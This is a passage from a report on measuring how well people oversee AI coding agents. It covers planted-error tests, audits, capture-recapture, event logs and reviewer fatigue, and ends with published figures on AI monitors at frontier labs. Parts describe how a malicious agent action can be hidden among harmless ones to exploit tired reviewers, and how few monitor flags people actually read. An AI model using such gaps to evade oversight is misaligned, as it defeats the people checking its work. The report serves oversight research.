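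But the planted images were easier to catch than the real items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of the images should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats. The scores are better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many weapons get through.

Comparing individual screeners requires a lot of data. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) compared each screener's scores on even and odd days. If the scores reflect a stable skill, people who do well on one set of days should also do well on the other. Among 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so chance accounted for most of the differences. A harder set of images for checked baggage produced a correlation of 0.70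 after one month and over 0.9 after six.

Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images a screener must see for their score to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences between people. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, as it does under European Union rules that require low scorers to be retrained. In the last half-year of the data, reaching 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

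The requirement grew because scores rose. Once most people catch over 90% of the planted images, their scores are too close together to distinguish them well. Screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

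The cabin-baggage data also lack a true false-alarm rate. The machines count alarms on bags without a planted image, but some of those alarms are correct, such as when a screener stops a real bottle of water. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% between screeners, so some of the high catch rates may have come from people who stopped more bags of every kind. The checked-baggage system measured a true false-alarm rate by also projecting complete images of harmless bags.

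Some planted errors also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. About 24% contained visible artefacts, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Implausible scenarios, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse, were also common. In all, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. Among images of loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with 8% of images of bags.

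Screeners at that airport had an average catch rate of 88%. If they caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. A coding tool could leave similar clues, for example if planted commands appeared slightly faster than the agent's own or lacked the agent's usual explanation.

### Blind samples in laboratories

Laboratories face the same problem when an outside body checks their accuracy by sending them samples whose contents it already knows. In a declared test the staff know which samples these are, while in a blind test the samples are disguised as ordinary work.

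Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent the same blood samples to up to 42 clinical laboratories, both as declared tests and blind. The laboratories returned unacceptable lead measurements for 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the blind ones. In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories passed the declared test but fell below the 80% pass mark on the blind samples. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences clinically insignificant, but the declared test still gave a much lower estimate of the laboratories' error rate.

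People who recognise a test can take more care over it than usual. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a sample several times and report the average when they know it is a test, but would measure a patient's sample only once. There is anecdotal evidence that some stop other work to concentrate on the test. A developer who recognised a planted prompt could read it line by line, then go back to clicking "yes" on the next one.

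The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to prevent this since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team invents cases and submits them through the police department's usual channels. The team makes up suspects and addresses, and several officers have agreed to let it send requests in their names. By 2018 it was aiming for invented cases to make up 5% of each section's casework.

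Analysts still recognised 51 of the 901 test cases they completed by the end of 2018. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality team started writing with their non-dominant hands. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody using it would have touched it. One firearms examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

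The laboratory gives analysts a gift card when they identify a blind case and fines them a dollar when they wrongly suspect one. They have to give their reasons, which the quality team uses to make better samples. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward makes analysts more alert to the programme. But if analysts kept their suspicions to themselves, the laboratory would not know which results to discount.

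A company testing developers could copy this with a button marked "I think this is a test". If developers caught 60 of 100 planted commands and had marked 20 of those 60 as tests, they caught 40 of the other 80, or 50%. The company should report both the 60% and the 50%, because someone may recognise a test only after noticing that the command is dangerous.

The quality team also had to check its own work. An analyst once reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality team had contaminated the sample while preparing it. A company could make a similar mistake by planting a deletion it thinks is dangerous when the developer knows the files are disposable.

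### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a target more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this prevalence effect in 2005 with simulated baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Experts also miss more when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammographers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* cautions that the cases were chosen for the study and don't measure the hospital's overall performance. It also argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect, which suggests that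 telling reviewers to be careful won't remove it.

A test in which cancer was common would therefore have put these mammographers' catch rate at 88%, although they caught 70% of the same cancers in the clinic. Planted errors can cause a similar overestimate. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous and a company adds planted errors to 3% of prompts. Developers then see about 30 times as many dangerous commands as before, and they may catch a larger share of the planted errors than they would of real errors if nothing were planted.

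They may also catch more of the real errors, which is one reason airports use planted images. Wolfe and colleagues tested this with newly trained airport screeners. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners went through several sets of bags, and only the fourth set contained many banned objects. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the next one, where such objects were rare again.

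However, Chen and Howe cite evidence that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen searches. A company that tests its developers in March and then stops should therefore not quote the March score for the rest of the year.

Frequently planting one type of error may also do nothing to help reviewers catch another. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people looked for a water bottle that appeared in 44% of searches and a gun that appeared in 1%. The frequent bottles did not help them find the gun. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from the smartphone game Airport Scanner to study how well players found different illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare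 Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Medical Xpress (2013) notes that half of all searches contained something to find, so players had no reason to stop looking. Planting many dangerous deletions might therefore not help developers notice a leaked password.

More catches may come with more false alarms. Chen and Howe compared the system used in Australian breast screening, where two people examine each image, with one in which a single person examined each image but also saw many planted targets. Their volunteers searched for letters or for blurred discs that resembled tumours. When volunteers searched for discs, planted targets raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate but left d′ about the same, because people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. Other studies that Chen and Howe review found that bursts of targets also improved d′, including among airport screeners,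 so the result seems to depend on the material.

Telling developers the result of each test might also change how they review everything else, perhaps by teaching them how rare errors are. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 106 people searched for a letter T among Ls and learned after each search whether they had been right. They missed more targets when targets appeared in 20% of searches than in 80%. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback. Rarity had no reliable effect on their misses, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare.

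A company could measure these effects by planting errors at different rates in randomly chosen teams. If teams with errors planted in 0.5% of prompts catch 40% of them, and teams with errors planted in 5% catch 60%, the 60% figure would be a poor estimate of the catch rate without tests. Comparing the teams' false-alarm rates would show whether the second group had become better at spotting errors or just more inclined to reject.

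### How many plants are enough?

If each plant is an independent test, the number needed to estimate a catch rate p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E².

Measuring a catch rate of 50% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes 96 planted errors. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, or 384. A company needs about 385 planted errors with each prompt design to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new design has raised the catch rate from 50% to 60%.

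Reviewers who catch all 30 planted errors could still be missing nearly 10% of errors. With a miss rate of 9.5%, they would have a 5% chance of catching all 30. When reviewers miss none of the planted errors, dividing 3 by the number planted gives an approximate upper limit on their miss rate, at 95% confidence. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% of errors therefore takes about 300 planted errors and no misses.

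The Houston laboratory comes closer to that standard. It judged all 901 completed cases satisfactory, and 810 remain after excluding those that analysts recognised and 40 in which firearms examiners knew they were checking a colleague's conclusion. For those 810, the shortcut gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the rate of unsatisfactory results. That limit applies to the whole mixture of cases, most of which were blood samples or seized drugs. The laboratory had completed only 10 blind cases in digital forensics, too few to rule out a failure rate of over 25% in that section.

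### One reviewer or a whole team

A team can collect enough plants without testing anyone very often. If 1% of prompts are plants, collecting 96 of them takes 9,600 prompts, or 192 for each developer on a team of 50. A single developer who answers 40 prompts a day would need 240 working days. By then, the agent and the developer's habits would probably have changed, so the average catch rate for that period might no longer apply.

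Scores based on fewer planted errors are mostly luck. If 20 developers all have a true catch rate of 60% and each sees 10 planted errors, the best will typically catch about nine and the worst about three. A manager who praised the best and retrained the worst would be responding to chance. If the retrained developer then caught six of the next ten, the training would appear to have worked.

The number of planted errors needed also depends on how much developers' true catch rates differ. If those rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 92 planted errors per developer. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, it takes 380. Airports have the same difficulty when nearly all their screeners score close to the maximum.

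Planted errors shown to the same person are not fully independent, which complicates pooling a team's results. In a team of 50, showing 100 planted errors to one developer doesn't measure how well the other 49 catch them. If 20 developers see five each, the loss of precision is modest. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, the 100 planted errors give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 to 12 points. Repeating the same planted error causes a similar problem, because 96 copies of one faulty command measure only how well people catch that command.

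A single result is weak evidence of a developer's general ability, but it can still be useful to that developer. Someone who has just approved a planted deletion command can reread it and see what they overlooked.

### Do plants resemble real errors?

The choice of planted errors can change the measured catch rate more than the sample size does. In the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the defect in 75% of cases in one task and 8% in another. A company could therefore report a high or low catch rate by choosing which kind of defect to plant.

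Reporting the catch rate for each type of error separately makes such a choice visible. The company can then weight the types by how often they occur in real work. If it planted equal numbers of both types, the overall catch rate would be about 42%. If 90% of real errors were of the type that is harder to catch, the weighted rate would be about 15%. The weights have to come from audits or incident records, which probably contain too few of the errors that are hardest to notice.

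Real errors can also be harder to catch than planted ones because the agent's earlier explanation makes them seem reasonable. An agent that misunderstands "clean up old branches" may explain its plan convincingly before it issues the command, and a reviewer who has read the explanation may share the misunderstanding. A planted deletion looks out of place without a similar explanation before it, so including one would make the test more realistic.

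Ghanem proposes measuring the gap by dividing the miss rate on the agent's own errors by the miss rate on errors from other sources. If reviewers miss 60% of the agent's own errors and 40% of planted errors from other sources, the ratio is 1.5, and the planted errors overstate the reviewers' catch rate. A company could collect the agent's own errors by running it on tasks with known answers and keeping the wrong results. Planting those errors would avoid much of this problem.

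### Suspicion and trust

Planting errors improves oversight if developers, knowing that any prompt might be a test, read every prompt more carefully. But the catch rate also rises, without oversight improving, if they recognise the planted errors and read the other prompts less carefully.

A more dangerous reaction is to assume that an alarming command is a test and approve it, expecting the software to block it. Buser and colleagues point out a related problem at airports, where screeners who only ever see planted threats may think a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contains no fictional item. Covert tests with real objects help counter that belief. A company can't test reviewers with real destructive commands, but it can count every approval of a planted one as a miss, even when the reviewer says they knew it was a test.

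Planting errors also involves deception. People can agree to it in advance, as airport screeners in effect do, since they know the system monitors them. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets because nobody could deceive professional radiologists this way in a real clinic. An employer can tell its staff how often tests occur, who sees the results and whether the results affect their pay.

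Planting errors is harder with paying customers, who might reasonably object if a product showed them a fake attempt to delete their files. Some would also conclude that the agent was less safe than it is. Anthropic avoided these problems by hiring 1,053 testers for its experiment with planted commands, but the testers weren't protecting their own work. A company could instead ask customers to volunteer, but volunteers are probably more careful than the average customer.

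Planting errors also takes staff time. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a blind programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time employees. Software can generate planted commands with less work than a laboratory needs to fake evidence of a crime, but someone still has to check that the errors are real, plausible and safe to show.

### Errors nobody thought to plant

A catch rate measured with planted errors applies only to the kinds of error that were planted. Errors based on past incidents will not include the new kinds of mistakes a new model makes, and a team that is unaware of a weakness is unlikely to plant an error that exposes it. People outside the team can suggest other errors to plant, and the agent's own wrong results provide some that nobody would have invented, but neither source is complete.

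Planted cases can nonetheless reveal faults their designers were not looking for, if someone examines how reviewers handled the whole case. In Houston, the quality team submitted a drug sample with a box ticked to request a fingerprint check of the packaging. The supervisor and the analyst both overlooked the box, and the drug analysis went ahead, which ruled out the fingerprint work. The laboratory added a third check for such requests, but it still counted the case among its 901 satisfactory results because a drug case passes if the analyst reports the expected drug.

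## What else should be recorded?

To find errors that nobody thought to plant, someone has to examine real work. A company can do this in several ways, which differ in what they estimate and leave out.

| Method | What it estimates | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of decisions | Error, catch and false-alarm rates in real work | Expert time | Errors the auditor also overlooks |
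| Independent double review | How many errors both reviewers missed | A second full review | Errors that are hard for everyone |
| Tracing escaped errors | How many known errors passed review, and how serious they were | Following work for months | Errors that never come to light |
| Judgement before recommendation | How often the AI's advice changes a reviewer's mind | Extra time per decision | Which of the two judgements was right |

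### Auditing approvals as well as rejections

In a random audit, an expert re-examines a sample of past decisions and judges whether each item was erroneous or sound. In the earlier log of 1,000 permission prompts, the reviewer rejected 30, and 24 of those rejections were justified. Suppose the expert also draws 200 of the 970 approved prompts at random and finds 4 that the reviewer should have rejected. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests about 19 missed errors among all the approvals. The company can now estimate all three rates:

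- The error rate is 4.3%, because 24 caught and 19 missed errors make 43 in 1,000 prompts.
- The catch rate is 24 out of 43, or 56%.
- The false-alarm rate is 6 out of 957 sound prompts, or 0.6%.

The catch rate is the least certain of the three because it depends on only 4 cases. The number of missed errors could plausibly be from 5 to 49, which puts the catch rate between 33% and 83%. If the company pooled 100,000 prompts with the same proportions and audited 2,000 approvals, the range would narrow to about 48% to 63%. The audit would take 100 hours at three minutes per prompt.

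The expert can save time by sampling risky actions more heavily. Suppose 70 of the 970 approvals were for actions that are hard to undo. The expert could check all 70 and a random 130 of the other 900. Each error among the 130 would then count as about seven, because the expert checked about one in seven of those 900 approvals.

Laboratories that screen cervical smears for signs of cancer already audit the smears they have declared normal, which are their equivalent of approvals. A US federal rule, as reproduced by OMB.report, includes a review of 10% of each screener's negative cases. The Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed a standard that would combine randomly selected cases with cases from patients at increased risk.

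Auditors miss errors too. In a public comment to a US advisory committee, Gill (2012) argues that rescreening probably catches a smaller share of errors than the original screening does. Gill's example of a laboratory deluding itself is one that rescreened 200,000 smears in three months and reported no errors by 33 of its 65 technologists. A company can correct for missed errors by dividing the number the auditor finds by the auditor's own catch rate. If the expert in our example notices 80% of errors, the 4 errors found become an estimated 5, and the reviewer's estimated catch rate falls from 56% to 50%. If the expert notices only half, it falls to 38%. The company can measure the auditor's catch rate by planting errors in the audit sample.

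Auditors may also disagree about what an error is. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model label 125 agent actions as three different reviewers. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of the actions safe, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Agreement was moderate (kappa 0.52, where 1 is perfect). These were simulated reviewers judging deliberately difficult cases, so people auditing routine commands may agree more. A company should still write down its criteria beforehand and have a second auditor judge a share of the sample. If the judgment depends on what the user meant by an instruction such as "clean up old branches", the auditor should ask the user within a day or two, while they still remember.

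### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Suppose Ana and Ben independently review the same large code change. Ana finds 20 errors, Ben finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's errors. If he also found half of all the errors, his 15 imply a total of 30. Their lists contain 25 different errors, so about 5 escaped both of them. In general, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

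where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and m is the number that both found. The estimate also gives each reviewer a catch rate, 67% for Ana and 50% for Ben.

Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones are in a later catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reports that software researchers adopted the method for inspections in 1992.

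The method requires separate lists, because nobody can count the overlap if Ana and Ben discuss the change first or if the tool stores only a merged list. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes another way to estimate error and detection rates, which doesn't use the overlap but needs data from several inspected items. Someone also has to confirm that the listed errors are real, because false alarms rarely appear on both lists and therefore inflate the estimated total.

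The more serious problem is that some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a body of work contains 100 errors. Half are easy, and each of two reviewers finds 90% of them. The other half are hard, and each reviewer finds 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 50 errors, and 41 of these are found by both. The formula gives an estimated total of 61. Together the reviewers have found 59 different errors, so the estimate implies that only 2 remain, but 41 do.

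Ghanem gives a general formula for this problem with an AI that writes code and a checker who reviews it, and the formula applies equally to two reviewers. The probability that both miss an error is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how much they tend to miss the same errors. Here each reviewer misses half the errors, so the product is 25%, and the covariance adds 16 percentage points to make 41%. Capture–recapture assumes that the covariance is zero.

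Anthropic's experiment with planted commands allows a check of the formula on real data, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Testers refused 143 of them, the classifier blocked 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives a total of 978, 7% below the true 1,053. But that total implies that 35 commands escaped both the testers and the classifier, when 110 actually did, so a small error in the total can mean a large error in the number that escaped.

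In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated thousands of inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. When all 30 defects were easy, the median estimate of the number of defects was 29. It fell to 20 when 10 of the defects were hard, and to 12 when 20 were hard.

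Tests on real inspections gave similar results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard, which required a typical error within 20% and ruled out methods that were occasionally far off. They recommend a more elaborate formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but it still needs at least four inspectors to meet that standard, and few companies will pay four people to review the same change.

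Two reviewers can still help a company decide whether to inspect again. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a company that accepts an inspection if it finds at least 57% of defects, the average for software inspections in a review they cite. If an inspection finds 20 of 30 defects but the estimated total is 24, the catch rate appears to be 83% instead of 67%. Both rates are above the minimum, so the company correctly accepts the inspection despite the error. In their simulations, the best formula for two reviewers led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

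It is usually safest to treat the estimated number of remaining errors as a minimum, unless the reviewers look for different things. If Ana checks security and Ben checks billing, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total.

### Tracing escaped errors

Some errors that pass review show up later, when a test fails or a customer complains. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies run "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", which track such errors in the work that AI does for the companies' own research and development.

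The company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs on the progress of training runs. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review they did and how much AI helped with the review. It would then describe any defects, rate their severity and note whether they were found during review, between review and use, or after the work went into use. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find, broken down by severity.

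The catch rate calculated from these records falls as more missed errors surface. Suppose reviewers found 60 errors in January's pull requests. By the end of March, tests and users have found another 15, so the reviewers seem to have caught 60 of 75, or 80%. By December that 15 has grown to 40, and the catch rate is down to 60%. A company that compared January's work with November's at the end of the year would think its reviewers had improved, because November's errors would have had less time to surface. It should measure both months' catch rates the same length of time after review.

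Comparing kinds of review is harder. If a company gives its riskiest changes a detailed review and trivial ones a glance, the risky changes may still produce more escaped errors. To compare them fairly, the company could randomly assign some medium-risk changes to one kind of review or the other. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may define a defect or a review differently, and that existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors. They expect this to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies, partly because most work now mixes human and AI writing, and someone has to label which is which.

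Working backwards from known harm finds errors faster but doesn't give an overall error rate. The CDC, the US public health agency, lists studies that re-examined cervical smears. One combined a random sample with targeted checks of high-risk patients and found problems in 0.28% of 3,962 smears, or about 11. Others re-examined the earlier smears of women later diagnosed with cancer or a serious precancerous condition, and found problems in 7.5% to 70.7% of those smears, depending partly on what counted as a miss.

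The women in the second group were much more likely to have had abnormal cells, so the higher figures don't show that laboratories misread that share of all smears. Similarly, a company that audits only sessions that ended in an incident will find many bad approvals. It can use them to design planted errors, but not to estimate how often its reviewers fail. Auditors who know that a session ended badly may also judge the approval too harshly. The company would reduce that bias by mixing in ordinary sessions without telling auditors which are which.

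### Recording a judgement first

When reviewers see an AI's conclusion before they decide, nobody can tell how much of the decision was their own. A product can separate the reviewer's judgement from the AI's influence by asking for that judgement first. Ghanem recommends this for actions with severe or irreversible consequences. For example, a reviewer would assess changes to login code before reading the agent's rationale. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI.

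Reviewers have to see a proposed command to judge it, but the product can withhold the agent's explanation, or a classifier's risk label, until they have given a provisional answer. It can then record both the provisional and final answers. Suppose a reviewer provisionally refuses 12 of 100 commands, then approves 8 of those 12 after reading the explanations. An ordinary log would show only the 4 final refusals. With the fuller record, an auditor can check whether the explanations in the other 8 cases prevented needless refusals of safe commands or led the reviewer to approve dangerous ones.

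If a provisional answer takes 20 seconds, asking for one on 100 prompts adds 33 minutes to a developer's day. Asking on a random 5 adds less than two minutes and still gives enough answers to average over a team. Asking first may also make people stick to a wrong answer, as they mostly did in the ten datasets described earlier. And a tired reviewer can click "yes" on the provisional question as thoughtlessly as on the real one, so a high share of decisions with a recorded first judgement doesn't show that anyone thought about them.

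### A better event log

All of these methods work better if the log records the circumstances of each decision. The table shows how one approval would appear in the decision event that Anthropic documents for Claude Code and in a fuller version. The approval is based on the branch-deletion incident, but the details are invented.

| Field | Bare event | Fuller event |
|---|---|---|
| Time and order | 14:32:07, event 212 | The same |
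| Tool and decision | Shell command, "accept" | The same |
| Source | One-time yes from the user | The same |
| User's request | None | "Clean up old branches" |
| What was displayed | None | Full command, agent's description, names of 14 branches on the shared server |
| Time on screen | None | 4 seconds |
| Severity if wrong | None | High: other people's work |
| Reversibility | None | Hard to reverse |
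| Position in session | None | 47th prompt, after 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Queue length | None | 3 other prompts waiting |
| Active setting | None | Manual mode, 12 allow-rules |
| Versions | None | Model and prompt design |
| Reason for rejection | None | Not applicable |
| Later outcome | None | Colleague reported missing branches after 2 days; auditor judged the approval wrong |

An auditor can see from the fuller event that the prompt included the branches' names and their location on the shared server, so the reviewer had the information they needed but little time to use it. If the prompt had shown only a cryptic command, the company would have had more reason to change the prompt than to retrain the reviewer.

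When a developer rejects an action, the reason is the most important thing to record. A short menu would be enough, with choices such as "dangerous", "wrong approach", "I changed my mind" and "I think this is a test". The answers would help show how many rejections in Claude Code are about danger.

The software should assign severity and reversibility by fixed rules before anyone answers. An auditor who assigned them after an incident would be influenced by hindsight, and an agent that misjudges a command may also misjudge its severity. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists twelve classes of action that could serve as a starting point for the rules. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, merging code is partly reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a payment is irreversible. Changing access permissions ranks near the top because it can also make later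 mistakes worse. Some commands, such as "python3 setup.py", don't fit any class because they could do almost anything. The log should record their effects as unknown, and the company should audit them as if they were irreversible.

The later outcome is the hardest field to fill. Anthropic's result event already records the size of a command's output and an error message if the command fails. Linking that event to the approval would show what happened when the command ran, but a mistaken deletion runs without any error message. The log therefore needs an identifier that connects the approval to the resulting commit, and from there to bug reports, reversals, incidents and audits. It should also mark planted errors and hide the mark from the reviewer.

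The financial-services draft would use such a log to help decide an agent's tier of autonomy. To be placed in the tier where a person approves important actions, an agent would need a log showing that the approvals were substantive. If people approved reflexively, the agent would be placed in the next tier of autonomy, regardless of its settings. The principle is sensible, but most of the suggested evidence, such as approval times, edits and rejections, is easy to produce without careful review. The draft also suggests planted-error tests, which are better evidence.

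### How much can one reviewer handle?

Position in the session and queue length matter because a reviewer's attention is limited. Suppose a developer supervises five agents, and each produces a prompt every two minutes. The developer receives 150 prompts an hour and has 24 seconds for each. If a careful review takes 40 seconds, an hour's prompts would take 100 minutes to review, so either the queue grows or the reviews get shorter.

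Turan modelled what this could mean for safety. A guard, which is software that scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a person. The simulated person catches every dangerous action at first. After a certain number of reviews, their catch rate drops by two percentage points with each further one, until it reaches 20%. Turan then varied how much the guard sent for review:

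| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the reviewer tires after 25 reviews and the guard sends 88% of routine actions for approval, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions has a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions to have any chance of success.

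None of these figures comes from observing people. Turan states that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The 125 actions were also unusual, since two-thirds called for a person's approval or an outright block. The model's fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The model is a good reason to measure fatigue, but a company can't use it to decide how many prompts to send.

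With a better log, a company could measure the effect directly by planting errors at random positions in the session and comparing catch rates by position and queue length. To separate fatigue from differences between people, it should compare each developer's catch rates early and late in their sessions.

Smear laboratories already connect workload to audit results. Under the federal rule, each screener has a workload limit based partly on the results of re-examined negative cases, and the laboratory reassesses that limit at least every six months. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. In August 2026, the Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed a limit of 80 gynecologic slides for New York. The federal maximum could easily become a quota, and Roberson (2012) quotes the rule's warning that it "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

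Audits also add to the workload. New York's 2016 proposal counts re-examined slides towards the limit of the person who re-examines them. A company should likewise count rechecked prompts towards its auditors' limits, because rechecking 200 approved prompts in a row is at least as tedious as checking them the first time.

### Privacy and surveillance

A log of what a developer saw, how long they looked at it and what they got wrong is also a detailed record of a person at work. Claude Code's telemetry is off unless an organisation turns it on. When it is on, every event includes the user's email address, according to Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic. By default, the events leave out the commands themselves. Logging the commands and omitting the email address would be more useful for measuring oversight, because an auditor needs to know what the developer approved but rarely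 who the developer was.

Some proposals go further than logging decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest software that would use AI to classify what is on researchers' screens, so that a company could see how much time its staff spend reviewing AI's work. They expect privacy concerns and propose reporting only averages and medians across all researchers. For several of their other measures, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with the figures combined into industry-wide totals.

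Reporting on groups also has practical advantages. Most people see too few planted or audited errors to be scored fairly as individuals, and people have reason to game a score that their manager reads. Stated reasons and provisional judgements are useful only if people give them honestly, which is more likely if the answers can't count against them.

A company could replace names with codes and let someone outside the reviewers' management hold the key. It could still compare a person's early and late decisions. It could keep the full text of prompts only for the decisions it samples, and delete that text after the audit. It could also publish no figures for groups of fewer than, say, ten people, because everyone in a team of four will know who made a particular decision.

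Group averages can hide a serious weakness. If nine reviewers catch 65% of errors and a tenth catches none, the average is still 58.5%, and the tenth may be the only person who approves changes to the payment system. Reporting results by type of action would expose some of these cases. Each reviewer should also see their own results privately.

Recording this can take little of reviewers' time. A developer who answers 40 prompts a day and rejects one or two would pick a reason from a menu once or twice and give a provisional judgement on two prompts, which takes about a minute. Most of the work falls to auditors and to the engineers who link approvals to later outcomes. A company that can't do this for every action could start with the actions that are hardest to undo.

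## What can outsiders conclude from published oversight figures?

People outside an AI company can't audit its reviewers' decisions or plant errors to test them, so outsiders rely on the figures the company publishes and the evaluators it lets in. The figures matter most for the agents that AI companies use internally, because those agents help build the next models.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The stated aim is to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

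Two months later, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, brought together what Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed about human review. They work at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from people to agents, including reviewing agents' work and making major decisions.

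### From monitor to person

Both companies use AI models called monitors to scan records of agents' sessions and flag those that look harmful. Auto mode's classifier evaluates an action before it runs, but most of these monitors process the record afterwards. At Anthropic, further automated steps filter and summarise the flags, and a person reads some of what remains.

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues took these figures from Anthropic's September post and its *Risk Report* (2026). The monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, so there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read at most 0.0001% of them. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between one and ten of every 100,000 internal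 coding sessions went to review.

Published figures can describe four different things: coverage (how much activity the monitors examine), volume (how many sessions they flag or people read), speed (how long each step takes) and detection (what share of the harmful sessions someone catches). Only detection corresponds to the catch rate, and it depends on every step in the chain. Suppose that agents produce 1,000 harmful sessions:

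| Step | Share that passes | Sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor examines the session | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 720 |
| The automated filter keeps it for a person | 50% | 360 |
| The person recognises the problem | 90% | 324 |
| Someone stops the agent before the harm occurs | 75% | 243 |

This company could truthfully report 90% coverage and say that its reviewers correctly judge 90% of the harmful sessions they read, even though it would prevent harm in only 24% of cases.

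### Fifty transcripts a week

People read 50 transcripts a week, so human review can catch problems in at most 50. That is enough if only 50 of the 100,000 weekly flags are serious and the filter picks exactly those. But if 1% of the flags are serious, there are 1,000 a week, and people see at most 5% of them.

Anthropic could narrow this down by having people read a random sample of the flags the filter discards. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, the share of serious cases among the discarded flags would probably be below 1%, but that could still mean up to 1,000 serious cases a week. To show that the filter discards fewer than 50 serious cases a week, they would have to read about 6,000 discarded flags and find nothing serious. If they read 50 flags a week, that would take more than two years.

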